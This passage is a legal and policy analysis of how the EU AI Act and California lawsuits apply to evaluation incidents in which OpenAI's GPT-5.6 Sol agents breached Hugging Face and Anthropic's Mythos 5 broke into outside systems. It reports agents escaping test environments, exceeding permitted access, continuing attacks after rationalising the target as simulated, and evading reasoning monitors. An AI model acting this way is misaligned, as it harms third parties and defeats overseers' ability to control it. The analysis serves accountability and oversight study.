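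GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case for OpenAI. Outside researchers were using it in July, and its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. To rely on Article 2(8) for this model, OpenAI would have to show that the test took place before the model reached the EU market.

Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations that it regularly runs before release. Even if those evaluations were exempt when they took place, the Commission could examine them as evidence of what Anthropic knew, or failed to notice, when it released a model. Months after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic discovered that an early version had broken into someone else's systems.

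By signing the Code of Practice, both companies also promised to assess risks throughout the model lifecycle, including during training. That promise is evidence of what they accepted as good practice, but it cannot make the Act apply to conduct that the Act excludes.

Both sides have good arguments about the exemption's purpose. Legislators wanted to exempt research until it affected the public, and laws against hacking still apply to laboratories. But developers often switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, so a complete exemption would leave some of the riskiest uses of a model outside the Act.

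### A duty without a fine

If the Act does cover these tests, the evaluation duty already applied when every known incident occurred, but the power to fine did not. Article 101, which provides for the fines, did not apply until 2 August 2026, and Article 49 of the EU Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed. The Commission could argue that the Act had announced these fines two years earlier. If the Court treats them as criminal penalties, however, the companies have the better argument, because the fines had been announced but did not yet apply.

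The Commission can avoid the problem by focusing on what the companies have done since 2 August, much as Berlin's privacy authority fined Deutsche Wohnen only for the period after the GDPR began to apply. Under the Code, a serious incident is a ground for a new full assessment within a reasonable time. The Commission could ask whether Anthropic reassessed Mythos 5 and OpenAI reassessed GPT-5.6 Sol, insofar as these models are on the EU market. It could also ask for safeguards under Article 93 without proving a breach.

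The January incident also shows a weakness in deadlines that are counted from when a company becomes aware of a problem. Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident, and the time allowed for responding did not start until then.

### What the companies published and what they changed

| Company | Published before July 2026 | Changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Preparedness Framework that promises tests with the best available harnesses, and a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU | Stronger isolation, monitoring of models' written reasoning in more tests, and clearer rules on who can stop a run |
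| Anthropic | System cards (reports on each model's abilities and behaviour) and an April update on how it monitors its internal coding agents | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, rules for outside testers, and new tests of behaviour before release |

OpenAI's pre-July frameworks focus on measuring what a model can do, and the Hugging Face test served that purpose. OpenAI said it switched off the filters it uses in its products to estimate the model's maximum ability. The Code encourages this practice by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation. A test without safeguards may therefore measure ability well and still be dangerous to run.

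Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

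Anthropic began cyber evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and added harder benchmarks as its models improved. In spring 2026 it also put considerable effort into securing its own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks outside testers to check that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may attack.

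### What later changes can prove

The companies' answers to the Commission's question about changed practices will be direct evidence about the period since August. They will be weaker evidence about the earlier evaluations, and how weak depends on whether the companies could have taken the same measures then.

Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored written reasoning, one of the most important measures, in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It therefore cannot claim that such monitoring was unknown in June. Anthropic did not need new research to check whether a test environment had internet access. These omissions look serious even by the methods of the time, though they probably look more obvious now than they did then. A reviewer could allow for hindsight by finding out how many other developers and testing companies made the same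 checks in early 2026.

It is less certain what monitoring would have achieved. OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned during its investigation to make a monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. To find out what it could have caught in June, OpenAI would have to run the monitor it had then on the stored transcripts. A newer monitor that Anthropic tested would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation.

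New tests of behaviour show even less about whether the old ones were adequate. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. As with the invented model, the new result is a strong reason to reassess Mythos 5, but it does not show that Anthropic should have thought of the test sooner.

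Records from before the incidents are better evidence of what the companies could have foreseen. Anthropic blames the incidents on a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on and a tendency to take harmful actions to complete a task. Its earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. A court could therefore treat the risk as known, as the English High Court did with infected blood, even if nobody had a test for the severe form.

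OpenAI's test results also contained a possible warning. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. In June, OpenAI could have known about the 198 unsolved tasks, but not the 93% figure. A useful test needs hard tasks, so it would be hindsight to assume that OpenAI should have seen the unsolved ones as a danger. However, it could have checked which of them had a solution.

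The companies' explanations can change as well, and the Commission would have received a different account from Anthropic in July than in the autumn. On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. After a later analysis of the same transcripts, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' written statements. When it reran the research model from points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

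Even the number of incidents depends on the method of searching. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. They were not. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic later scanned about 481 million, finding no further cases of similar or worse severity. Its earlier practice of reviewing samples was much weaker. If a random sample covers a fraction f of all runs, the chance that it includes at least one of the six runs behind the first three incidents is

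1 − (1 − f)^6,

or about 47% for a 10% sample. Anyone could have done this calculation before the incidents, so a reviewer can use it without hindsight. The reviewer would still need to ask whether checking every run was affordable at the time.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident

At least two lawsuits have followed the Hugging Face incident, both in San Francisco Superior Court. They depend more on what OpenAI knew than on whether its test methods were current.

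Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law and competed unfairly. LASST also alleges that staff or officers caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants an injunction rather than damages. Since January 2026, a Californian law has barred the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still show that it was itself injured, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

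California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. According to Farrell's *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out for problems that other developers also face, and described the company's response to the incident as extensive and transparent.

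Bonta seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, so a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

The strongest evidence for the claimants comes from OpenAI's own report. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication between agents and some unauthorised internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of this activity. The evaluations resumed after staff removed some of the agents' access. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have prompted an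 earlier response.

Even with that concession, whether OpenAI was at fault depends on what a careful company would have done with the team's observations in June. OpenAI would have to explain why the observations did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. On 20 July, OpenAI also described pausing a different model after it escaped its test environment and posted to a public website, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If OpenAI knew about that escape before 10 July, it had a further warning.

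Dates matter just as much to the claim that OpenAI misled the public. Bonta alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. The omission could support his case if OpenAI knew about the others when it published the lower figure. If it found them later, the figure may have been accurate at the time, and the remaining question would be how soon OpenAI should have corrected it.
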